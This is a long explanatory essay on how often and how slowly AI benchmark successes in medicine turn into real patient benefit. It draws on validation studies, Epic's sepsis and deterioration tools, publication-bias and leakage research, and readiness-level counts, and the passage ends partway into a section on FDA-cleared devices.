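# How often AI benchmark successes have led to real-world benefit, and how long it took

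## From a test score to a benefit: the stages and the terms

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of stored cases whose correct answers the testers already have, and a benchmark result is a system's score on them. Developers usually announce a new system with such a score. A benefit is a real-world gain, such as a death avoided, an hour saved or a profit earned. Several steps separate the score from the benefit, and each takes time and can fail. Medicine has the fullest record of these steps, because researchers register many of their trials and regulators publish lists of the devices they allow on the market. Much of the vocabulary for the steps also comes from medicine.

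The steps between a test score and a benefit matter to arguments about AI policy. People who want development to speed up, slow down or pause have to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, and they often infer the benefits directly from a capability result. For example, they may argue that because a model passes a medical licensing exam, every year of delay must cause deaths. That inference depends on how often and how quickly such results lead to benefits for patients, which past cases can at least partly show before anyone forecasts benefits. The answer is unsettled even in medicine. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools, but leaves open how much of the impressive evidence holds up in ordinary clinics.

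### One invented tool, seven stages

Suppose a university hospital builds a program that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays and gives each image a score between 0 and 1. (The program and all its numbers are made up.) The full sequence of stages would be a benchmark result, external validation, prospective evaluation, a randomised trial with an intermediate outcome, a trial with a final outcome, routine use, and a measured benefit at scale.

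The builders start with 2,000 old X-rays from the hospital's archive, half of them from patients who turned out to have cancer. Medical papers call a score on such data retrospective accuracy, and often express it as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one patient with cancer and one without. The patient with cancer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The invented program gets 0.96 on its 2,000 X-rays.

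AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a model with a high AUROC can still be useless. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but relying on the estimates would then steer women who almost certainly have cancer away from the advanced surgery they need. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful.

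A high benchmark score can also come from the wrong skill. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the medical images from 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. OpenAI's GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, compared with 66.3% with the images and 20% expected from guessing. On a second benchmark, from the medical journal JAMA, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without the images, so most of that score had little to do with reading images. Many of the questions are public, and the model's training data may have contained some of them.

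External validation means testing the finished model on data from a place or time that wasn't used to build it. Internal validation tests it only on data held back from the original set. At a second hospital the lung program's AUROC drops to 0.85, because the program had learned to recognise images from a portable X-ray machine as well as tumours. The first hospital had used that machine to take images of its sickest patients at the bedside. Published models often lose accuracy at this stage. The builders fix the fault, test the program at a third hospital and get an AUROC of 0.95.

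Unlike the earlier stages, prospective evaluation tests a system on cases as they arrive, before anyone has the answers. Its mildest form is the silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as prospective testing in the intended clinic without any effect on patient care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a notice about that review, reports huge variation in how teams run silent trials and no clear guidance, so two tools that have both passed one may have passed quite different tests. Failures at this stage often have mundane causes. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on stored images and then failed in Thai clinics, where poor lighting and slow internet made it reject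 images or time out.

The mix of patients changes as well. Suppose the lung program raises an alert for 90% of patients with cancer and, wrongly, for 10% of those without. On the 2,000 archive X-rays, that gives 900 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 90%. Among 2,000 people at a screening clinic where 1% have cancer, the program finds 18 of the 20 cancers and raises 198 false alerts. Its positive predictive value is then 18 out of 216, about 8%, although it ranks patients just as well as before. Whether one correct alert in twelve is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Van Calster and colleagues note that the commonly recommended cut-off for the ovarian model accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, because missing a cancer is so much worse. A false alert that leads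 to one extra scan is even easier to accept.

A randomised trial assigns people or cases by chance to get the system or not, so any difference between the groups beyond luck comes from the system. Trials usually begin by measuring an intermediate outcome, a result on the way to benefit, which for the lung program might be the number of early cancers found. A program that is as accurate as it was in earlier tests can still fail to improve this outcome, because radiologists may override it or may already be catching the same tumours without it.

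Final outcomes are the benefit itself, here fewer deaths from lung cancer. The extra tumours found might be slow ones that would never have killed anyone, in which case the first trial would succeed and the trial measuring deaths would fail. Final outcomes also tend to be rare, which makes them expensive to study. For example, AI can highlight the anatomy for the surgeon in gallbladder surgery, but *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* warns that better technical performance or workflow "cannot be assumed to reduce bile duct injury". Major bile duct injuries are so uncommon that proving a reduction would probably take many hospitals and long follow-up.

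Routine use begins when staff rely on the program in their ordinary work, without researchers present. A hospital may decline to buy the program, or buy it and later stop using it. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, considers AI harder to deploy for clinical work than for administrative work such as note-taking, and lists the lack of randomised trials as one obstacle. Accuracy can also drift as patients and equipment change. Yet *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor models in practice or retire them.

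The last stage is measured benefit at scale, meaning evidence that the program reduced lung cancer deaths across a region or country by enough to outweigh the harm and cost of false alarms. An effect found in a trial at a few keen hospitals may shrink elsewhere, though perhaps more often nobody measures it there.

Real systems do not always follow this order. Many medical products reach the market without a randomised trial, and a chatbot can reach patients with only exam scores as evidence. Companies outside medicine have a shorter route and use different terms. For example, an online shop scores a new recommendation model on logged data from past visits, and this offline metric is its benchmark result. It then runs a randomised trial, called an A/B test, by showing the new model's recommendations to a random half of its visitors. Clicks gained are an intermediate outcome, and profit is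 the final one.

### Rates, lags and the starting set

A translation rate is the share of successes at one stage that succeed at a later, named stage. The rate is meaningful only if the starting set is named too. In medical AI, *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) reports that a review of COVID-19 prediction models judged 7 of 606 published models (about 1%) potentially useful in practice. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study which found that researchers had evaluated three of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices (0.2%) for clinical effectiveness. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues), a review of published trials, found positive primary results in 70 of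 86 (81%). These figures are compatible because they start from different sets (published models, cleared devices and published trials) and end at different stages.

Unpublished failures distort every one of these sets. Trials without a statistically significant result are less likely to be published, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, attributes this mainly to investigators and sponsors not submitting them, rather than to journals rejecting them.

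A success rate calculated from all published papers is distorted in two opposite ways. It leaves out models that scored badly and were never published, which makes the rate look higher than it would for all attempts. It also includes models whose published scores are too high and which later fail, which lowers the rate. White and colleagues collected 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found clear excesses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the usual thresholds for "acceptable", "good" and "excellent", and shortfalls just below them. If results were reported honestly, the distribution should be smooth. The excesses also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, which suggests that researchers reanalyse their data or select results before submitting a paper.

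Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, found the same problem using a different method. Among published models that detect brain disorders, reported accuracy falls as the number of patients rises, even though more training data should never make a properly built model worse. They argue that small studies give erratic scores and the lucky high ones get published, while repeated tuning against the same test cases (overfitting) inflates the scores further. They corrected statistically for both effects to estimate the best accuracy each field could reach. For detecting schizophrenia from brain scans, the estimate was 73% (range 70% to 81%), and a later study of 1,100 people reported 80%. For autism, it was 87% (range 80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%, so even the corrected estimate was probably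 too high.

The set of all validated models would be cleaner in principle, but no complete register of validation attempts exists. A team whose own model performs much worse at a second hospital has little reason to report it, so the share of models that kept their accuracy will tend to look too high.

Product lists give a more reliable denominator because the FDA publishes every clearance. But they omit tools that were abandoned before clearance, and companies may have unpublished evidence about the cleared ones. Three in 1,357 is therefore a count of public evaluations only, and the other 1,354 devices may still be useful.

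*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed 316 health-AI studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov that finished before 2021. Within three years, 79% had disclosed no results, either on the registry or in a journal. Randomised trials did better, but only 27 of 74 (36.5%) had disclosed results. The search may have missed some results because it relied largely on papers including the trial's registration number. If Han's 81% success rate held for the trials that disclosed results, then of 100 completed randomised trials, about 36 would report results and about 30 would report success. The true success rate would be 30% if all the undisclosed trials failed and 93% if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, and the two studies sampled different trials, but the 81% figure clearly shouldn't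 be applied to trials in general.

Lag is the time between two stages, so it also depends on which stages are named. If the lung program's benchmark paper came out in 2018, its trial results in 2023, and hospitals adopted the program in 2026, the lag to routine use is eight years from the benchmark result and three from the trial. Average lags include only the systems that reached the later stage. A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it, and published trials will give a much more optimistic forecast than published models.

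### Are the benchmarks at fault?

Researchers on health AI agree that there is a large gap between test scores and results with patients, but they disagree about its cause, and so about what benchmarks are good for. In *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should be used to select candidate models, but never to justify putting one into use. They want more prospective studies, and policies that reward them. Their abstract has two versions, one stronger than the other. The weaker version is that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, which a good record of past cases could confirm or refute, while the stronger is a claim of principle, that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot" establish readiness.

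They report that many systems with strong retrospective accuracy failed in practice, while others with modest scores helped patients. They don't define the set of systems these were drawn from, so we can't calculate a rate for either outcome. Reiter thinks benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches even though they cannot identify good ones. But if systems with modest scores sometimes help patients, a strict filter would reject some useful systems.

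Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, instead place the fault in unstated assumptions. Their case study is a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as medical assistants for the public. The models alone named the right condition 95% of the time from tidy, doctor-written descriptions. People using them were right 34% of the time, no better than people without them. Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap by assumption. Accuracy fell to 83% when the questions were in patients' own words, and then to 64% when a back-and-forth conversation replaced the single question. They attribute the remaining 30 points to the person, who must accept the model's answer and act on it. Their summary for general readers, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*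 (2026), gives the example of a patient who dismisses the advice of a model that has correctly identified appendicitis.

On this account, better benchmarks could close about half the gap, since developers can collect real patients' questions and real conversations. Only experiments with people can address the other half. The split comes from one trial, and Raman and colleagues warn that it may not generalise and that the share attributed to each assumption depends on the order in which one relaxes them. They also limit the argument to fields like health care, where the result depends on how people use the answer. In coding, they say, a test can closely resemble the real job.

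Their claim that poor design is not the cause looks too strong as a general rule. When GPT-5 keeps most of its score on an image benchmark after the images are removed, the benchmark is poorly designed. *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that researchers can and should check empirically whether a benchmark captures the real task it stands for. In practice the two groups largely agree, because both want trials before deployment. Raman and colleagues also propose a "BenchmarkCard", a form on which a benchmark's designers state who wrote the questions, whether the exchange has one turn or several, and who makes the final decision. They have not yet tested whether such cards help hospitals make better choices.

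## Testing published models on new data

When the invented lung program moved to a second hospital, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Reviewers can check how typical such a fall is by collecting papers that give two scores for the same model, one on the builders' own data and one from an external validation. These reviews leave out the many models that never get a second test, and poor second results often go unpublished, so the average falls they report are probably smaller than the true ones.

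### How much accuracy models lose

The best-known count comes from radiology. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed studies from 2015 to early 2021 of deep learning (AI that uses many-layered neural networks) for diagnosing disease from medical images. They found 86 algorithms with scores on both the developers' own data and outside data, and 70 of these (81%) did worse on outside data. Some of the drops were trivial, but 42 algorithms (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, including 21 (24%) that lost at least 0.10. Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with larger losses, so a hospital reading one of these papers would have had little basis for predicting how much worse the algorithm would do on its own patients.

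A second review, by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, started from 535 deep-learning papers published between 2015 and 2019 and could compare the two scores in 77 of them. Accuracy fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% rise to a 44% fall. Sixty of the 77 (78%) lost 10% or less, very close to the 76% of algorithms in the first review that lost less than 0.10. The two reviews cover much the same years, so they probably share many papers and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Kelly and colleagues thought publication bias was a real possibility because so many scores were high both inside and outside the original hospital.

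There is less evidence on newer models. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six eligible studies from 2022 to mid-2025, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. Six studies are too few to establish that newer models work better on new data than older ones did. A single summary number can also hide a problem. One of the six studies tested a program that detects broken necks on scans, using older trauma patients. Its sensitivity (the share of real fractures it flagged) was 86%, compared with 85% before, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every 100 patients without a fracture.

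Falls in AUROC also look smaller than they are, because the scale effectively starts at 0.5, the score of a coin flip. Researchers on heart disease therefore often measure the change from 0.5:

change = (new AUROC − original AUROC) ÷ (original AUROC − 0.5)

A model that drops from 0.80 to 0.75 loses 0.05 of its 0.30 margin over chance (0.50), or 17%. A model that drops from 0.70 to 0.60 loses half of its ability to tell patients apart. By the same measure, the lung program lost 24%.

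*External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to a much larger set of 1,846 external validations. These covered 556 of the 1,382 models in a registry of models that estimate risks to the heart and circulation. Almost all of these models use classical regression, not deep learning. The median loss was 11%, but a quarter of the validations showed a loss of 32% or more, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.7%.

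The abstract of that paper says 81% of validations scored below the original, which is too high. The count behind that figure appears to include more than 500 validations that had no original score to compare with. Of the 1,147 validations where both scores exist, 795 (69%) scored lower than the original.

Clinicians on the team also graded how closely each new group of patients resembled the original one, using factors such as where the patients were recruited, which treatment they received and in what era. The median change was −3.7% for closely related groups, −9.0% for related groups and −17.2% for distantly related ones. Only 7% of the graded validations used closely related patients, so most tested a model on a noticeably different group.

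Who ran the test may matter too. Validations published in the same paper as the model had results 9.8 percentage points better than those by unconnected authors. After Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the gap shrank to 5.5 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. One good result isn't conclusive either. Researchers have validated the logistic EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying from heart surgery, 94 times, with AUROCs ranging from 0.48 to 0.90.

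All of these figures come from tests that someone chose to run and publish. Members of the same research group avoided this problem by running the tests themselves. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues ran 158 tests of 104 published heart models on patient records from completed clinical trials. The median AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, a median loss of 49%, more than four times the loss in the published validations. I expect selective publication to explain some of that difference, but not all of it.

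Trials admit a narrower range of patients than ordinary clinics, so their patients are harder to rank. The team could match only 104 of 674 candidate models to a suitable trial.

### Epic's hospital tools

Many of the models in these reviews were probably never used outside research, but hospitals use the models that Epic Systems sells every day. These models run inside Epic's records software, which holds the records of more than 325 million patients and has about 41% of the US market for inpatient records. Epic trains the models on data from a small number of hospitals, and customers can use them as delivered or retune them on their own patients.

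*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 independent validations with more than 2.3 million patients and compares the results with the figures in Epic's documentation. The last column below applies the measure from 0.5 to these numbers.

| Epic tool | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC | Loss, measured from 0.5 |
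|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | Intensive care transfer or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 (7 studies) | 3% |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (3 studies) | 42–55% |
| Unplanned Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 (5 studies) | 13% |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 (3 studies) | 33% |
| Patient No-Show | Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 (2 studies) | 56% |
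| ICU Mortality | Death after admission to intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (1 study) | 3% |

Two of the six tools matched Epic's figures, the readmission model scored slightly lower, and the other three scored much lower. A seventh tool, which predicts whether an emergency patient will need a bed, scored 0.84 in its one independent test, but Patel and colleagues list no figure from Epic to compare it with. Their headline finding that no model exceeded 0.79 is true only of the five tools with more than one study.

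Performance also varied widely between hospitals. The Deterioration Index scored 0.85 at one hospital and 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients. The sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single study. A hospital that bought either tool based on its average score could have found that it performed much better or much worse than that.

The shortfall matters most for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. In a 2021 study of 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan, 6.6% developed sepsis, and the first version's alert had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. For every 1,000 patients, the alert therefore caught 22 of the 66 with sepsis, missed 44, and raised 159 false alarms. Its positive predictive value was about 12%, compared with 6.6% for alerts on patients picked at random. The model did better than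 chance, but staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Unlike the first, it adds together many small decision trees, and hospitals can retune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had retuned it first. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. This is the clearest case in the record of a developer fixing a model after outside tests had shown its weaknesses.

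The new version still raised many false alarms. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Even in the system with the best AUROC, 0.92, only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, because fewer than 2% of all its patients developed it. These figures count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. If staff responded to every score above the cut-off, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

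A model's measured accuracy can depend on how researchers score its predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of a sepsis model silently, without retuning, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When the researchers scored the model once per stay, the usual method, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each correct one. When they scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

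The gap is mostly because the usual method scores patients with and without sepsis differently. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays are short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which leaves little time for a false alarm. Many hospitals also mute the alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. Wong and colleagues got higher AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours when they scored individual predictions. Their hospitals had retuned the model, but the two teams also averaged over predictions differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference retuning explains.

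### Why the scores fall

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training cases along with the real ones. Suppose researchers have 200 blood measurements from each of ten patients, five of whom died. Even if none of the measurements were related to death, one or two would probably separate the dead from the survivors perfectly by luck. A model using one of those measurements would have an AUROC of 1 on those ten patients and about 0.5, no better than chance, on new patients. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia*, a 2026 review of models that predict a drop in blood pressure after anaesthesia begins, describes a reported AUROC of exactly 1.000 in a test on 318 patients. The review calls this biologically implausible and almost certainly a result of overfitting. The only model in the review with a true external validation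 had an AUROC of 0.654.

Careful methods reduce overfitting, and there is some evidence that models built with them perform better on new data. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model*, graded the methods behind 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury and compared the grades with the results of 245 external validations. Models with sound methods gained a median of 8% in discrimination, measured from the chance level of 0.5, while models with weak methods lost 18%. The usual weaknesses were too few patients, poor handling of missing data and no proper internal validation. Only four of the models had sound methods, so the evidence is weaker than the number of validations suggests.

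Leakage is a different fault, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during development. The original score is then too high, however many patients there are. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields that build models from data, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

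They sort the errors into three groups. In the simplest, the builders fail to keep training and test data apart, for example by leaving scans of the same patient in both, or by using the test cases to help choose the model's inputs. In the second, the model uses an input it should not have, such as one that stands in for the answer. In the third, the test cases don't represent the situation the paper makes claims about, as when a model meant to forecast the future has trained on data from after the events in its test.

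Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses from four of these papers and found leakage in all of them. For example, one team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

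The 648 papers don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because each survey on the list picked its own papers. One survey of legal prediction found errors in 156 of 171 papers, while one in brain imaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect the total is far too low. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, reports that people who look systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample. Papers in prestigious journals can have leakage too. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, in the same newsletter, mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that collected over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

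External validation catches only some kinds of leakage. Testing at a new hospital prevents duplicate patients from inflating a model's score, but an illegitimate input can still inflate it if the new hospital records that input too. The first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients the doctor had already diagnosed. Wong and colleagues list this as a likely reason for the model's poor performance, along with Epic's definition of sepsis and the model's limited ability to generalise. Version 2 addressed the earlier criticisms of method together, so it is not possible to tell how much each problem had affected performance.

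Accuracy can also fall because the new patients are different, even if nobody has made a mistake. A model that relies heavily on age will rank patients well if they range from 20 to 90, but badly if they are all about 80. In the Boston hospitals, version 2 of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.86 overall but 0.75 among patients over 69. To estimate the size of this effect, Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUROC each heart model would have had in the new patients if its risk estimates had been exactly right. About half of the loss in AUROC came from the narrower mix of patients, and the other half from errors in the models' risk estimates.

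The mix of illness also affects performance. Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at spotting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that begins on the ward, which is harder to predict. It did worst at Michigan, where 39% of cases began in the emergency department, and better at the Emory and MetroHealth systems, where 72% and 60% did. New patients can also make the task easier. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a 2026 review of models for an eye cancer, includes one whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because tumours there progressed at a different rate.

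Two hospitals may be predicting different things, because there is no single test for sepsis and researchers identify it by applying different rules to patient records. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics and the patient's organ failure score had risen by two points. The Boston team used a shorter version of the organ score. Both rules miss sepsis that doctors never treated. Once an alert is in use, it may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn the patient into a recorded case, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new version was introduced.

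The remaining cause is shortcuts, which are features that accompany a disease in the original data without being part of it, like the portable X-ray machine that misled the lung program. Unlike overfitting, a shortcut involves a real pattern that holds for every patient at the first hospital, so neither more data from there nor a careful internal test will reveal it. Suleman and colleagues describe evidence that AI can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models which rely on such cues do worse in new places. The obvious remedy is more varied training data. They cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays in which models trained across five institutions outperformed single-site models on outside images. In another study they cite, adding artificially generated lesions to the training scans raised a multiple sclerosis detector's external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933.

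### Accurate models that may not help

The Deterioration Index kept its AUROC on new data, but it is unclear from these studies whether it helps patients. In one study of seven hospitals, 6% of alerts were correct at a cut-off that caught half of the patients who deteriorated. Validation studies rarely measure what nurses do after an alert, or whether they were already worried about the patient.

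Wong and colleagues checked the second point for sepsis. They counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which rises in sepsis. Version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order, depending on the health system. So there was some time to gain, but Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not measure whether anyone used it or whether fewer patients died.

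Decision curve analysis uses stored data to estimate whether decisions based on a model would be better than decisions made without it. It counts the necessary treatments a model would lead to and subtracts a penalty for the unnecessary ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack, and that doctors consider a treatment worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 20%, which amounts to accepting four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Each unnecessary treatment therefore subtracts a quarter of a point. If a model flags 300 patients and 45 of them will have a heart attack, the other 255 are treated unnecessarily, and the score is 45 − 255 ÷ 4, or about −19. Treating nobody scores zero, so the patients would be better off without the model, even though the people it flags have one and a half times the average risk.

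Gulati and colleagues ran this calculation on their heart models, using cut-offs between half and twice the average risk. At one or more of these cut-offs, 91% of the models did worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. Adjusting the models to the new patients, sometimes only by correcting the average risk, removed much of the danger. The calculation assumes that doctors always follow the model, but a model that nobody consults neither harms nor helps patients.

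## Counting how many models reach use

Reviews of external validation can't show how many models are never externally validated or how many reach hospitals. To find out, researchers collect every paper in a field and count how many describe each stage of development. Usually a few percent are at the clinical end, and people easily misread this share as a model's chance of success.

### Stage counts in three fields

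Intensive care attracts model builders because its monitors and records produce so much data. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies of AI designed for adult intensive care, found in a search running from July 2020 to June 2024. It graded each study on a nine-level readiness scale, which intensive-care researchers adapted from one NASA invented for its own technology. The invented lung program would have reached level 4 with its archive score, level 5 at the second hospital and level 6 in a silent trial. It would reach level 7 once it ran as part of the radiologists' daily work, and level 8 when a study measured its effects on care. Level 9 is routine use.

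*Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (Siira, Johansson and Nygren, 2025) applied the same scale to 86 papers, published from 2000 to September 2022, on systems that take a patient's medical history or sort patients by urgency (triage).

| Level | What the paper describes | Intensive care | History-taking and triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A problem, a proposal, a prototype or a newly built model | 936 (74%) | 58 (71%) |
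| 5 | External validation | 302 (24%) | 18 (22%) |
| 6 | Real-time testing | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | A trial run in the normal workflow | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | A study of clinical effects | 15 | 1 |
| 9 | Routine use | 0 | 2 |
| | Total | 1,263 | 82 |

In intensive care, 25 papers (2%) describe a model running in a clinical setting, and 15 of those measured whether it was effective. The triage column adds up to 82 because four of the 86 papers were reviews and have no level. Siira and colleagues report that 88% of papers got no further than validation, but their total includes those four. Without them the share is 93%.

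Reaching level 9, the top of the scale, implies little about benefit, as the two triage papers at that level show. One examined how emergency nurses responded to a triage tool, and the other examined who used a symptom-checking chatbot in a large health system. Both tools were in use, but neither study was designed to show that patients fared better.

A cruder count of AI for eating disorders gave a similar result. In *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research*, Caliskan, Sari and Binokay (2026) sorted 66 papers from 2016 to 2025 into three levels and found that 77% of the models had not gone beyond the laboratory. Two papers described systems in clinical use.

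Berkhout's team continued an earlier review, which covered everything up to July 2020 and found only 494 studies, so they could also measure change. The share of papers reporting external validation rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, while the share beyond validation rose only from 1% to 3%. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, pooled 34 systematic reviews up to December 2025 and still found no evidence of routine use. Reviews lag behind the papers they cover, so this is weak evidence about 2025 itself.

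The 2% average combines tasks with very different rates. Predicting death was the most common aim in the intensive-care papers, but none of the 403 studies with that aim got beyond validation, compared with 13 (21%) of the 62 studies of models that analyse video or images. A likely reason is that staff can't tell from a forecast of death what to do differently, whereas a program that reads an ultrasound image does a job somebody already has to do. A forecaster who knows what a new model is for should therefore expect a rate quite different from 2%.

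### COVID-19 models

Reviewers judged few covid-19 prediction models potentially useful, even though hospitals urgently needed help deciding whom to isolate, admit or move to intensive care. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covers 66 models from 51 papers found by 7 April 2020. Some diagnostic models had reported AUROCs above 0.99. Using a standard checklist, the reviewers judged all 66 to be at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that the reported accuracy was probably too high, and recommended none of them. Typical faults were comparing patients with unrepresentative healthy people, or leaving out patients who were still ill when the study ended. Reviewers later judged 7 of 606 models potentially useful, which is the 1% given in the opening section.

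*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* later tested such models on new patients. Every model for predicting death in the July 2020 version of the Wynants review had a high risk of bias on at least one part of the checklist. The project excluded only the models with the worst faults, because a stricter rule would have left almost nothing to test.

Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 papers they found, 62 passed their quality screen. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* repeats their conclusion that the models had no potential clinical use because of flawed methods and biases.

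The reviewers judged the models by how researchers had built and described them, and did not check which ones hospitals used. Hospitals may have used some that the reviewers thought unsound, or left some of the seven promising ones unused. So the 1% is the share of models the reviewers thought worth trying, and can't be compared directly with the 2% from intensive care.

### Evidence behind products on sale

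Every device on a list of authorised products has already reached the market, so the remaining question is how many have evidence from patients seen after the study began. US rules require little such evidence. Of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 97% came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial.

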